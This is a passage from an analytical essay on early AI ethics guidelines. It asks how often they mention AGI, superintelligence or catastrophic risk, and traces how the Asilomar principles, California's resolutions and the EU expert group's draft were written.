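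Still, a weaker version of the observation is plausible and would matter for catastrophic risk. Engineers in 2018 could test a hiring system for bias with existing software, but they had no comparable tool for showing that a future superintelligence would stay under control. A committee that preferred problems with known fixes would have had a reason to leave out superintelligence, even without wanting to suppress the topic.

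### Differences between kinds of issuer

*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* points out that most reviewers looked for common ground. Schiff and colleagues also looked for disagreement, in documents dating from January 2016 to July 2019, and used a finer scale than presence or absence. They gave a topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if a document mentioned it in passing and 2 if the document treated it substantively. A one-sentence principle in a short code could still get a 2.

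| | Governments and intergovernmental bodies | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Average topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Share discussing a specific law in detail | More than half | About a third | About a fifth |

Company documents covered fewer topics, perhaps partly because they were shorter. They did not clearly treat those topics more superficially. When Schiff and colleagues averaged scores only for the topics a document raised, all three groups scored between 1.5 and 1.63 out of 2. Companies also consulted fewer people. About three-quarters of their documents came from a closed process, meaning a single organization or a small committee. About three-quarters of government documents came from more open processes, and about half came from highly participatory ones, which could include workshops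 or a public comment period.

Governments wrote more than the other groups about unemployment and economic growth. NGOs paid more attention than companies to accountability, hostile use and misinformation. Companies gave relatively high priority to social responsibility and trust, and also stressed bias and transparency, which they could present as problems with technical fixes. Jobin and colleagues similarly found that most proposals for technical ways to achieve transparency came from the private sector, while proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and nonprofits. Hagendorff's observation therefore fits companies better than the whole genre.

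Such comparisons depend on which organizations count as companies. Hagendorff reports that industry guidelines covered an average of 9.1 issues and those from science 10.8. But he counted both versions of the IEEE's guidelines as industry, and the IEEE is a professional association. Without them, the industry average falls to 6.8. Zeng and colleagues grouped the IEEE and the Partnership on AI with academia and nonprofits, and OpenAI with industry, while noting that OpenAI called itself a nonprofit. They found that companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, but they had only ten documents from industry and four from governments. Schiff's larger sample is better evidence, and its main results changed little when the team moved a few organizations between groups.

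### Documents after 2020

Most of these counts describe documents from before the middle of 2019. *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (2022) covers 70 documents from 2017 to 2020. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) extends slightly later, including seven governance documents from 2018 to 2021. Gornet and colleagues summarize that study as finding that transparency is common everywhere, while confidentiality stands out in North America, fairness and security in Europe, and accountability in Asia. They list only 29 documents for the study, too few to show much about any one region.

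Gornet's own collection is more recent, but it contains only texts listed in earlier studies or inventories, which probably skews it toward the boom years. The team sorted the documents' vocabulary into three broad kinds: technical, regulatory, and business or innovation. Transparency and trust appeared in all three. Gornet and colleagues think these ideas have become so common since 2018 that they no longer distinguish one kind of document from another.

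They also knew of no study that had followed the themes over time. This is a serious gap for the displacement account, which holds that one concern grew while another shrank. A total that pools documents from 2016 and 2019 would look the same whether mentions of catastrophic risk had faded during those years or had been rare from the start.

### Intent, priority and effect

Even a perfect count of themes would not show why the writers chose them. Schiff and colleagues found that companies stressed social responsibility but covered fewer topics and engaged less with law. The companies may have been trying to look good, or they may have had a narrower view of what a company is responsible for. The team suggests interviewing the people who wrote the documents.

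Zeng and colleagues warn that a document with low coverage may just have a different emphasis. They still conclude that many AI companies have not taken safety seriously, which they cannot establish from keyword counts. They also find that most of the principles they examined do not cover AGI or superintelligence, but this too may reflect a different emphasis.

Counting how often principles appear also doesn't measure their priority, since an organization can list ten principles and consider one far more important than the rest. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should come first when they conflict. For example, larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. A document that calls for both adds one to the count for fairness and one to the count for privacy, but the counts don't record the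 conflict.

Counting themes in documents can't show what happened after they were published. Schiff and colleagues considered recording whether each document proposed a way to monitor or evaluate results, and whether the monitors would come from outside the organization. They dropped the idea, partly because the great majority of documents had no such proposals. Hagendorff concludes that guidelines mostly do not affect people's decisions, but he had to rely on evidence from outside his table to reach that conclusion.

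## Whether the documents mention general AI or catastrophic risk

At least six of the 21 documents Hagendorff compared mention AGI or superintelligence, and two of the six explicitly name a catastrophe. His table of issues does not include AGI, superintelligence or existential risk, which he covered separately in a discussion of what guidelines omit. In the 2019 preprint of his study, he wrote that the most striking omission was that no guideline in his sample discussed the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats. If that were true, it would seriously weaken the continuity account.

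### The claim in 2019 and in 2020

*Minds and Machines* published the study in February 2020 without that sentence. In this version, Hagendorff distinguishes omissions that have no good reason, such as political abuse of AI, from omissions he can justify. He considers the omission of AGI justified because AGI is "purely speculative". But he adds that guidelines could have discussed prohibiting some lines of research, since a significant part of the AI community considers AGI and its dangers likely. He also softened the conclusion. In the preprint, malevolent AGI is among the topics that guidelines do not mention, while in the article these topics are "not or very seldomly mentioned".

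The article still refers to the "fact" that AGI is not discussed in the guidelines. In one respect this claim is stronger than the original, because even a positive passage about AGI would refute it. The OpenAI Charter, which is in the sample, states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Publisher Correction to: The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) only replaces a low-resolution copy of the table.

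The claim is still wrong under Hagendorff's rule for counting issues, which accepts brief mentions in very short texts. The Asilomar principles (646 words), the Beijing principles (766) and the OpenAI Charter (441) are all that short. In the preprint's table, the Beijing principles get a mark for public education about AI, although they have only one sentence on education. They have two on AGI and superintelligence. The three longer documents contain whole paragraphs on the subject, and one has a chapter.

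The word "malevolent" gives the preprint's claim a little more support, since the White House and EU texts are about losing control of AI rather than about AI that intends harm. But Bostrom's argument never depended on malice, and the claim also covered existential threats in general.

### A recount

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints its main passages on the subject. The EU text in Hagendorff's sample is AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* (2018), which the European Commission's expert group released for comment before writing the final version. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) came from a group of Chinese research institutions, with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as lead drafter.

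The table shows whether each document mentions AGI or superintelligence, whether it names a catastrophic risk, and whether it recommends any action on advanced AI.

| Document | AGI or superintelligence | Catastrophic risk | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, Oct 2016 | Several paragraphs on "General AI" | Humans "extinct at worst" | Invest in "research on longer-term capabilities" |
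| IEEE, first draft, Dec 2016 | A chapter on both | Less direct: unintended behavior becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable | Researchers should adopt a safety mindset |
| Asilomar principles, Jan 2017 | A clause on superintelligence | "catastrophic or existential risks" | Plan for the risks in proportion to their expected impact |
| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | AGI is the main subject | Less direct: uses that "harm humanity" | OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and help it |
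| AI HLEG draft, Dec 2018 | Self-improving AGI | Less direct: AGI "might lose alignment with human values" | "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks |
| *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, May 2019 | Both | None, only "potential risks" | Encourage research and consider "strategic designs" |

The choice of test makes a large difference to the result:

| Test | Documents out of 21 | Share |
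|---|---|---|
| Mentions AGI or superintelligence | At least 6 | 29% |
| Names a catastrophic risk outright | At least 2 | 10% |
| Names one outright or less directly | At least 5 | 24% |
| Asks for action on advanced AI | At least 6 | 29% |

These counts are minimums, since a passing mention in one of the longer texts, such as the AI Now reports or the IEEE's 2019 edition, could have been missed. They are enough to refute a claim that no guideline discusses the subject, but not to determine how many documents leave it out.

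Three of the six documents appeared between October 2016 and January 2017, near the end of the public alarm, and the other three between April 2018 and May 2019, at the height of the boom. The later three suggest that the growing number of texts on fairness and privacy did not push AGI out of the genre altogether. However, six documents are too few to show a trend, and the most alarming wording in the table comes from the earlier three.

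### A long passage that argues for low priority

The White House report passes all three tests, but its main advice is not to let superintelligence drive policy. It describes much the same scenario as Bostrom's, in which AI systems design ever better successors until people can no longer understand or control them. If such machines controlled many critical systems, people would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Two paragraphs later, the government's Committee on Technology judges that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

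The committee's first reason was that it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. Its second was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

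The second reason is more interesting because it does not require anyone to settle how dangerous superintelligence would be. It resembles the agreements that Stix and Maas later proposed, in which people with different worries support the same policy. But it depends on the claim that the different worries call for the same policies, and rules on data protection do little to keep a very capable system under control. Research funding is the only item on the committee's list aimed directly at advanced AI, and a government that accepted the argument could easily adopt the other items and forget the funding.

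Readers at the time focused on different halves of the passage. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the sentence about little impact on policy. Eight days later MIRI, whose research by then aimed to prevent this kind of disaster, called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended long-term research.

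Before writing the report, the officials asked the public for information, and MIRI's selection of the replies shows sharp disagreement. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology center thought that people who feared rogue AI misunderstood what AI is. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios kept to "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". But Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and Bostrom's institute, FHI, sent a list of research topics that it considered ready for funding. The committee therefore gave superintelligence a low priority deliberately, which a count of mentions would not show.

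### The long-term clause in the Beijing principles

The Beijing principles are a better example of a document that includes advanced AI without playing it down. They have 15 items, grouped under research, use and governance. The last, "Long-term Planning", calls for "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and for "strategic designs" to keep AI good for people and the natural world in the long run.

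This mild clause does not describe what could go wrong or assign the research to anyone. But prominent organizations were behind it, including Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among its members, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) treated the mention of AGI and superintelligence as a sign that the text had more substance than the OECD's principles of the same month, which the article called bland.

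The clause probably owes a lot to Zeng, its lead drafter, who had already noticed the gap in other documents. A few months earlier, Zeng and two colleagues had compared 27 sets of principles and recommended that future ones include "Long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI" (artificial superintelligence). They argued that long-term planning would allow arrangements for potential risks to be made in advance. The Beijing clause uses nearly the same vocabulary.

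This also casts doubt on Hagendorff's explanation for the supposed omission, which is that most guidelines came from computer scientists, who tend to find strong AI absurd. Zeng worked at an institute of automation, the IEEE is an association of engineers, and OpenAI was a research laboratory.

He was right that many computer scientists were skeptical. Stephen Smith, replying to the White House on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. Sven Koenig, for a computing association's AI group, thought superintelligence was decades away and perhaps impossible. But the field as a whole did not consider the idea absurd. The White House report cited a survey of AI researchers in which half thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, and most expected AI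 to surpass people eventually.

### How common the omission is

Zeng and colleagues' comparison of 27 proposals is better evidence on the genre as a whole than Hagendorff's remark, because it included AGI and superintelligence as one of its ten topics. They found that most of the proposals did not cover that topic. At least one did, since one proposal covered all ten.

Their method could err in both directions. The starting keywords for the topic were only "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". The team might miss a document that used different words to warn about machines smarter than people, but would count a document as covering the topic even if it dismissed superintelligence as a fantasy. They also extracted only the text they considered directly relevant, which was usually the titles of principles, with explanatory comments where necessary. This works for a short list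 but is a poor way to find a paragraph on AGI deep inside a long report. "Most" therefore fairly describes short lists of principles in 2018, but is less certain for the longer documents in Hagendorff's sample.

Zeng's team also compared companies, governments and a third group of academic and nonprofit bodies. Dotan (2021), in *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, read the resulting chart as showing that corporations mentioned AGI "much more" than the other groups. This seems surprising at first, since companies are supposed to have used their principles to divert attention.

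The likely explanation is OpenAI, whose charter the team counted among the ten industry documents. The chart shows how often each topic comes up on average, and a single document devoted to AGI can raise that average substantially. If one document used the term ten times and the other nine never did, the group would average one mention per document. Zeng and colleagues do not mention AGI among the differences between groups that they discuss in the text. The chart is therefore weak evidence for any claim about ordinary technology companies.

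### Silence and denial among companies

Google's principles of June 2018, Microsoft's six principles and the tenets of the Partnership on AI are the best-known company lists, and none of them mentions AGI, superintelligence or a catastrophic risk.

Brevity explains only some of these omissions. Microsoft's principles are 75 words long, about enough for six headings and a phrase on each, but Google's are 882 words long. The Beijing principles, the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter are all shorter than Google's and still mention advanced AI.

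IBM gave the opposite answer to OpenAI's. In its *Principles for the Cognitive Era* (2017), which Zeng's team analyzed, the company asserted that "Cognitive systems will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency" and stressed AI that would "augment human intelligence". Hagendorff's comparison did not cover this statement, because his sample instead included *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which IBM published a year later.

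IBM's 2017 sentence contains none of Zeng's three starting keywords for AGI, but it was almost certainly a reply to the alarm of the previous years. It answers only part of that alarm, because Bostrom's scenario does not require a conscious machine, only one that pursues its goal capably. The denial of "independent agency" is more relevant, since a system that never acts on its own would not resist its owners. IBM's prediction may have been sincere, but it also suited a company selling these systems to businesses.

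IBM's denial is more informative about the three accounts than silence would be, because it shows that IBM had thought about the subject. It fits the displacement account better than the other two. It doesn't fit the continuity account because IBM rejected the concern rather than preserving it, and it doesn't fit the routinization account because IBM gave nobody a task. However, one company's statement can't show what happened at Google or Microsoft.

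### "Safety" and "human control"

The counts so far leave out a much larger group of sentences, which ask for AI to be safe, reliable or under human control without naming a particular danger. Hagendorff's preprint records safety in 71% of the documents and human oversight in 57%. If these sentences cover catastrophic risk, most of the genre addressed it; otherwise, the share is something like the 10% or 29% from the recount.

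Counting a safety principle as concern about catastrophe assumes the continuity account, and counting it as silence about catastrophe favors the displacement account with no better justification.

The marks also don't reliably show whether a document mentions general AI or catastrophic risk. The White House report describes people losing control of their own future, but it gets no mark for oversight and control. Google's list gets marks for both safety and control.

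Sometimes the surrounding sentences show whether a passage is about catastrophic risk. In the EU draft, AI HLEG defines human autonomy as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems", and explains that for a consumer this means a right to know that an AI system is involved, to opt out and to withdraw. Without that explanation, the definition could come from a book about machines taking over. The same document defines safety as making sure that a system does what it should without harming users, resources or the environment. A researcher worried about superintelligence could accept this definition, but it gives no hint of a harm larger than an ordinary accident.

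But the group also wrote, in the draft's discussion of human oversight, that AI systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". Learning systems improve with feedback, such as a reward for a good result, and feedback becomes sparse when nobody can check most of what a system does. In 2016 FHI had raised nearly the same problem with the White House, asking how to ensure that algorithms "behave as intended when the feedback signal becomes sparse or disappears". FHI called this "scalable oversight" and listed it among research topics for "long term concerns".

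The resemblance is close enough to suggest that the idea, and perhaps the phrase, reached the EU's experts from research on advanced AI, but it does not establish that they shared the worry behind it. Even in 2016, people could have endorsed the same principle on scalable oversight for different reasons. Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, also recommended research on it in a reply to the White House, but he described it as building systems "independent enough not to need constant supervision" and wanted better and safer products. FHI wanted algorithms to act as though people were watching closely even when they were not.

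Two documents in the recount have a distinct passage about AGI even though they also cover safety or control in general terms. The Beijing principles ask for "controllability" under the heading "Control Risks", and the EU draft has separate requirements on safety and human oversight. The drafters evidently did not think this general wording was enough to draw attention to AGI. This is a slight reason to doubt that "safety" stood for catastrophic risk in documents with no such passage, unless their drafters had wanted one and could not agree on it.

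## How the Asilomar principles were drafted

The people who drafted the Asilomar principles wanted passages on advanced AI, and they agreed on five. FLI published the list of 23 principles in January 2017, when few of the better-known documents existed. Most of the principles cover topics such as privacy, safety and shared wealth, but one explicitly names existential risk. FLI, an existential-risk organization, therefore helped found the genre and put existential risk in the same list as those other concerns. The displacement account can't be right about how the genre began, though it could still be right about what happened later.

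### From a long list to 23 principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organizers reviewed reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it into draft principles by looking for overlaps. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the principles, compared them to a meta-analysis. He thought the field needed someone to consolidate the proposals that groups such as the White House and the IEEE had already made.

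Before the conference, FLI surveyed the participants and revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts, added several principles, improved others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all the participants which versions they supported. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

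FLI's account does not give the number of candidates dropped, the text of the rejected versions, or the exact support for each adopted principle. The rejected versions could have shown whether participants turned down a stronger statement about existential risk. The threshold probably favored mild wording. FLI's conference page names about 160 people, so if all of them answered the survey, 17 who disliked a sentence could keep it off the list.

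Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's blog post, describes the drafting less solemnly. The small groups met over lunch. Some people rolled their eyes, others became very invested, and a few tables reportedly nearly came to blows. The blogger considered most of the candidate principles "generic platitudes".

FLI put the final text online and invited signatures. CSER (2017) counted more than 1,500 by the end of January. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) later listed 5,720, fewer than a third of them from AI and robotics researchers. By comparison, *FLI Open Letters* lists 11,251 signatures for the institute's 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Tom Gruber of Apple signed the principles as individuals, without committing their companies to anything.

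### Who took part

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn 2017) lists the speakers and participants. Ariel Conn worked for FLI and was one of the organizers. The table names some of the people from the main companies and existential-risk organizations.

| Organization | Some of its people at Asilomar |
|---|---|
| DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman |
| Google | Peter Norvig, Eric Schmidt, Ray Kurzweil |
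| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano |
| Facebook | Yann LeCun |
| Microsoft | Kate Crawford |
| IBM | Guruduth Banavar, Francesca Rossi |
| Apple | Tom Gruber |
| Baidu | Andrew Ng |
| FLI | Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Richard Mallah |
| FHI | Nick Bostrom, Owain Evans |
| CSER | Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn, Huw Price |
| MIRI | Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Critics of present-day systems also attended, including Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who founded the AI Now Institute later that year. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch each had a speaker on the policy panel. Ng was among the skeptics about superintelligence. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and the Open Philanthropy Project. CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the center's researchers and advisers had helped develop and agree on the principles.

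The first day of the main conference, the sequel to FLI's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, was largely about economics and jobs. The second was about human-level AI and superintelligence, and the final morning covered law, policy and ethics. The blogger behind Slate Star Codex saw this order as a way to make superintelligence respectable, because researchers could tell their friends that they had come to hear about unemployment. One popular talk was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The blogger thought the meeting convinced everyone that everyone else valued such research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

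One guest's impression suggests that talk of jobs and biased algorithms at Asilomar gave people cover to discuss superintelligence. The displacement account doesn't allow for this relationship between the two kinds of concern.

### The three groups of principles

The list has five principles under "Research Issues", thirteen under "Ethics and Values" and five under "Longer-term Issues". The research principles call for beneficial rather than "undirected" intelligence, funding for research on beneficial uses, exchange with policymakers, a cooperative culture, and no cutting corners on safety to win a race. The "Ethics and Values" principles, which cover safety, transparency, responsibility, human values, privacy, shared benefits, human control and autonomous weapons, most resemble the documents that came later.

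None of the 23 principles mentions fairness, bias or discrimination, though most later documents did. ProPublica had published its report on bias in court software eight months earlier. Principle 8 covers courts, but its standard is a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit, and a court could give one for a biased score.

Some concern about advanced AI also appears outside the last group. Under Principle 10, on value alignment, people should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals match human values. In FLI's account, Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained the principle by saying that robots won't revolt but will "optimize whatever we tell them to do". This is Bostrom's argument about badly chosen goals, listed here under ethics.

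### The long-term principles, 19 to 23

Principle 19, Capability Caution, is that people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do, because there is no consensus. It covers only "strong" assumptions, and it doesn't mention danger or warn against the opposite error of assuming that AGI must be near. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) took it to mean that it is safer to assume no limits at all, which goes further than the text.

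Everyone Conn interviewed about principle 19 accepted it, but for very different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared it to cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case. Banavar of IBM didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become. Yet IBM's denial of "independent agency" in its own principles that year is close to the kind of assumption the principle warns against.

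Principle 19 looks like the kind of agreement without shared reasons that Stix and Maas later recommended. But they wanted such agreements to produce a policy, and people can comply with principle 19 just by keeping an open mind.

Principle 20, "Importance", calls for care and resources to match the effects of advanced AI, which "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". The claim is hedged with "could", and the principle doesn't specify whether the change would be good or bad, who should pay for the planning, or how much. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who worked on the IEEE's guidelines, told FLI that she expected profound change even before AI became "advanced".

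Principle 21, Risks, is the one that names "catastrophic or existential risks". It requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", which usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The principle gives no estimate of that probability, so people who consider it negligible can sign without promising much.

Lin worried about how to calculate the expected loss. If the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 0.000001%, or one in 100 million, the expected loss among the 7.5 billion people alive is 75 lives, which might justify a small research grant. If we also count a trillion people who might live in the future, it is about 10,000 lives. It is unclear from the wording whom to count, or whether to trust such a calculation when the probability is little more than a guess.

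Soares, who directed MIRI, objected instead that the principle was too vague. In Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), he argued that attention to a risk should depend on how much good it can do, since people may be unable to reduce the largest risk. In a version with "more teeth", he warned of "enormous global accident risks" from mishandling machines that can learn and plan as well as people, and called for researchers to have close enough relations that nobody would feel pressure to cut corners. His alternative suggests that the adopted wording was milder than MIRI would have liked. But the article appeared two months after the conference, so it is not evidence that participants voted his version down.

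Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed the same principle but was uneasy about its implied premise that AI had a significant chance of posing an existential risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he said catastrophic risks worried him more than existential ones, and that a narrow AI system could cause a catastrophe if people deployed it foolishly. His example was an automated trading system that lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. He could support the principle with such systems in mind because it also covers catastrophic risks.

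**Principle 22, Recursive Self-Improvement,** has the firmest language of the five. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could quickly get out of hand. It covers only systems designed to do this, so a system that acquired the ability unexpectedly would fall outside it. It also does not specify any measures, though much of the alarm of 2014 came from the fear that nobody had adequate ones. In the months after the conference, the Future of Life Institute published articles on individual principles. The index in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* has articles on principles 19, 20 and 21, but none on 22 or 23.

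Under Principle 23, Common Good, superintelligence should be developed only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious of the 23 and asked whose ethics would count if people did not share any. It also rests on the assumptions that someone may build superintelligence and that its developers could direct it toward an ideal. By 2025 FLI was instead calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

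None of the five principles specifies who has to act. Compliance with principle 21 is also harder to check than compliance with principle 12, on personal privacy, which gives people "the right to access, manage and control the data they generate". A user can ask a company for a copy of her data and see whether it arrives. The EU had already passed the General Data Protection Regulation, which made such access a legal right. But nobody can tell whether a laboratory has complied with principle 21 until people agree on the probability of disaster, the size of the harm and what counts as a matching effort.

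Some principles outside the long-term group are also vague. Principle 18 only requires that people avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Weld supported the aim but pointed out that each side in a race could blame the other and carry on.

### Objections and replies

Weld's main objection was that discussing superintelligence distracted people from job loss and from terrorists who might use AI. The displacement account claims the reverse, that attention to more immediate problems drew concern away from superintelligence. Weld also regretted that the conference had spent so little time on making systems explain what they had learned. He still wanted some people to work on AGI. He said he was "a little bit torn" about signing, partly because the principles were not ranked by priority, but he agreed with their spirit.

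A second complaint concerns who got to decide. FLI's undated page on the *Asilomar AI Principles* describes its conferences as "invite-only". Outsiders could sign the finished text but had no vote on it. Participants often praised the mix of people, and Rossi, in Conn's *Francesca Rossi Interview* (2017), stressed that experts from many disciplines had taken part, "not just AI people". But the economists and philosophers were also guests of FLI, so their presence answers only the narrower charge that computer scientists wrote the list alone. Slate Star Codex adds that most participants were American or European, and that they realized they lacked comparable contacts in China and Russia, which they would need to head off an arms race.

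Defenders of the vague wording saw the text as a starting point. Banavar said in Conn's *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (2017) that general principles gave the community something to rally around and a basis for deeper research. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, called the list "a work in progress". This defense is weaker because FLI did not revise the list. The version that California legislators considered in 2023 still had the same 23 principles.

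Few participants were confident that the principles would be enforced. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), called a culture of trust and transparency a "nice ideal" that some organizations and governments might not follow, but she still thought it important to set out guidelines. Lin considered norms much better than nothing but expected "a rough ride" if they were the main defense. He also anticipated Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine by pointing out that AI has no licensing or required training.

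### California's two resolutions

In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the principles "as guiding values" for AI development and public policy. He told Techwire, a news service covering government technology, that AI would shake the foundations of just about every policy area, and mentioned that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles. According to LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Assembly adopted the resolution in June and the Senate followed on August 30, voting 39 to 0. The resolution's 73 sponsors included 52 Democrats and 20 Republicans.

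The vote gave the principles a legislature's approval but no legal force. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote a historic show of support but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kiley's statement in it was about shared values and California's competitive edge and did not mention catastrophe.

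On August 14, 2023, the Assembly voted 74 to 0 to adopt a nearly identical resolution by Assembly member Josh Hoover. Nine days later the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee, and Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) records no further action. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed, although neither chamber voted against it.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analyzed this second resolution in *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), six weeks after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The staff acknowledged fears that AI could end the human race, but wrote that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement. One page earlier, they had reprinted principle 21, which refers to existential risks. Hoover praised the resolution for including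 principles such as "safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability", although none of the 23 is about fairness.

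## How the European Union's ethics guidelines were drafted

An existential-risk organization hosted the Asilomar conference, but not the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), whose members disagreed about AGI until the end of their work. The group included a passage on long-term risk in both its published draft of December 2018 and its final guidelines of April 2019, so we can compare the wording before and after the argument.

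### Six sets of principles under five headings

The Asilomar principles reached AI HLEG in condensed form through AI4People, a project whose 2018 paper listed the philosopher Luciano Floridi first among its 13 authors. The group's draft took five ethical principles from AI4People, which had surveyed nine principles from the Commission's ethics advisers and 36 from five other sources: the Asilomar list, the Montréal Declaration, the second draft of the IEEE's guidelines, a report by a House of Lords committee and the tenets of the Partnership on AI.

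AI4People sorted the principles under four headings from a standard medical ethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's choices) and justice (treat people fairly). It then added a fifth, explicability, which combines being able to understand a system with being able to hold someone accountable for it.

Such a synthesis groups principles by the broad duty each one serves. The expert group liked the result because it preserved most of what earlier bodies had proposed and clarified what the proposals were for. The method works well enough for a principle such as privacy, which is easy to recognize as protection from harm, but badly for Asilomar's five long-term principles.

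| Asilomar principle | Nearest heading | What the heading leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 19: make no strong assumptions about the limits of AI | None | The whole principle, which is about what people may assume |
| 20: advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth | None | The claim that advanced AI matters this much |
| 21: plan for catastrophic or existential risks | Non-maleficence | The size of the harm, and effort in proportion to expected impact |
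| 22: strictly control self-improving systems | Non-maleficence | Self-improvement, and the word "strict" |
| 23: develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all | Beneficence | Superintelligence |

Another reader might put one or two of these under different headings, but the missing words would still be missing. The group's draft explained the harm in "Do no harm" as "physical, psychological, financial or social". It then discussed personal data, discrimination, vulnerable groups, political polarization and the environment, but did not mention losing control of AI. "Do no harm" does forbid causing human extinction, but readers learn what a heading covers from the explanation under it.

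The long-term principles could fade at this stage even if nobody opposed them. Medical ethics developed largely around doctors and their patients, and none of its headings covers a small chance of a disaster that affects everyone. Anyone who wanted AGI in the European text had to add a separate passage.

### How 52 people reached a consensus

The Commission appointed 52 experts in June 2018. According to slides that Metzinger (2019) prepared for a European Parliament event, 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and research institutes, and 10 from civil society. Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, complained that only four of the 52 were philosophers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, was also a member, and CSER staff advised the group, according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*.

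In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, half the group, by including lobbying associations. They also pointed out that the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

The group had nine months to finish its guidelines and was supposed to write policy recommendations at the same time. Smuha, its coordinator, mentions another Commission expert group that had the same nine months but only nine members. The experts met five times before releasing the draft on December 18, 2018. Over the next six weeks, more than 500 people commented through an online form, and representatives of the EU's member states gave their views in January. After four more meetings, the last on March 18 and 19, the group delivered the final text, which the Commission published on April 8.

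Under the rules of procedure, the members had to adopt the guidelines by consensus, or by a vote if consensus proved impossible. Anyone who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. All 52 signed, including Metzinger, who then became the document's best-known critic. But according to a note on the first page, members did not necessarily agree with every statement, so their signatures show only that they preferred signing the whole text to publicly refusing.

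Smuha's main point is that this rule kept any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. The rule also gave a few determined members considerable power over a single sentence, because the group had to satisfy them or accept a public dissent.

### One passage in two drafts

The first chapter of the December draft contained the ethical principles and a list of five "critical concerns". Four were about current or near-term uses of AI: identifying people without their consent, systems that pass as human, scoring of citizens by governments, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, was "Potential longer-term concerns". The table compares section 5.5 with the passage in the final guidelines.

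| | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | First chapter, with the ethical principles | Closing section, after the assessment list |
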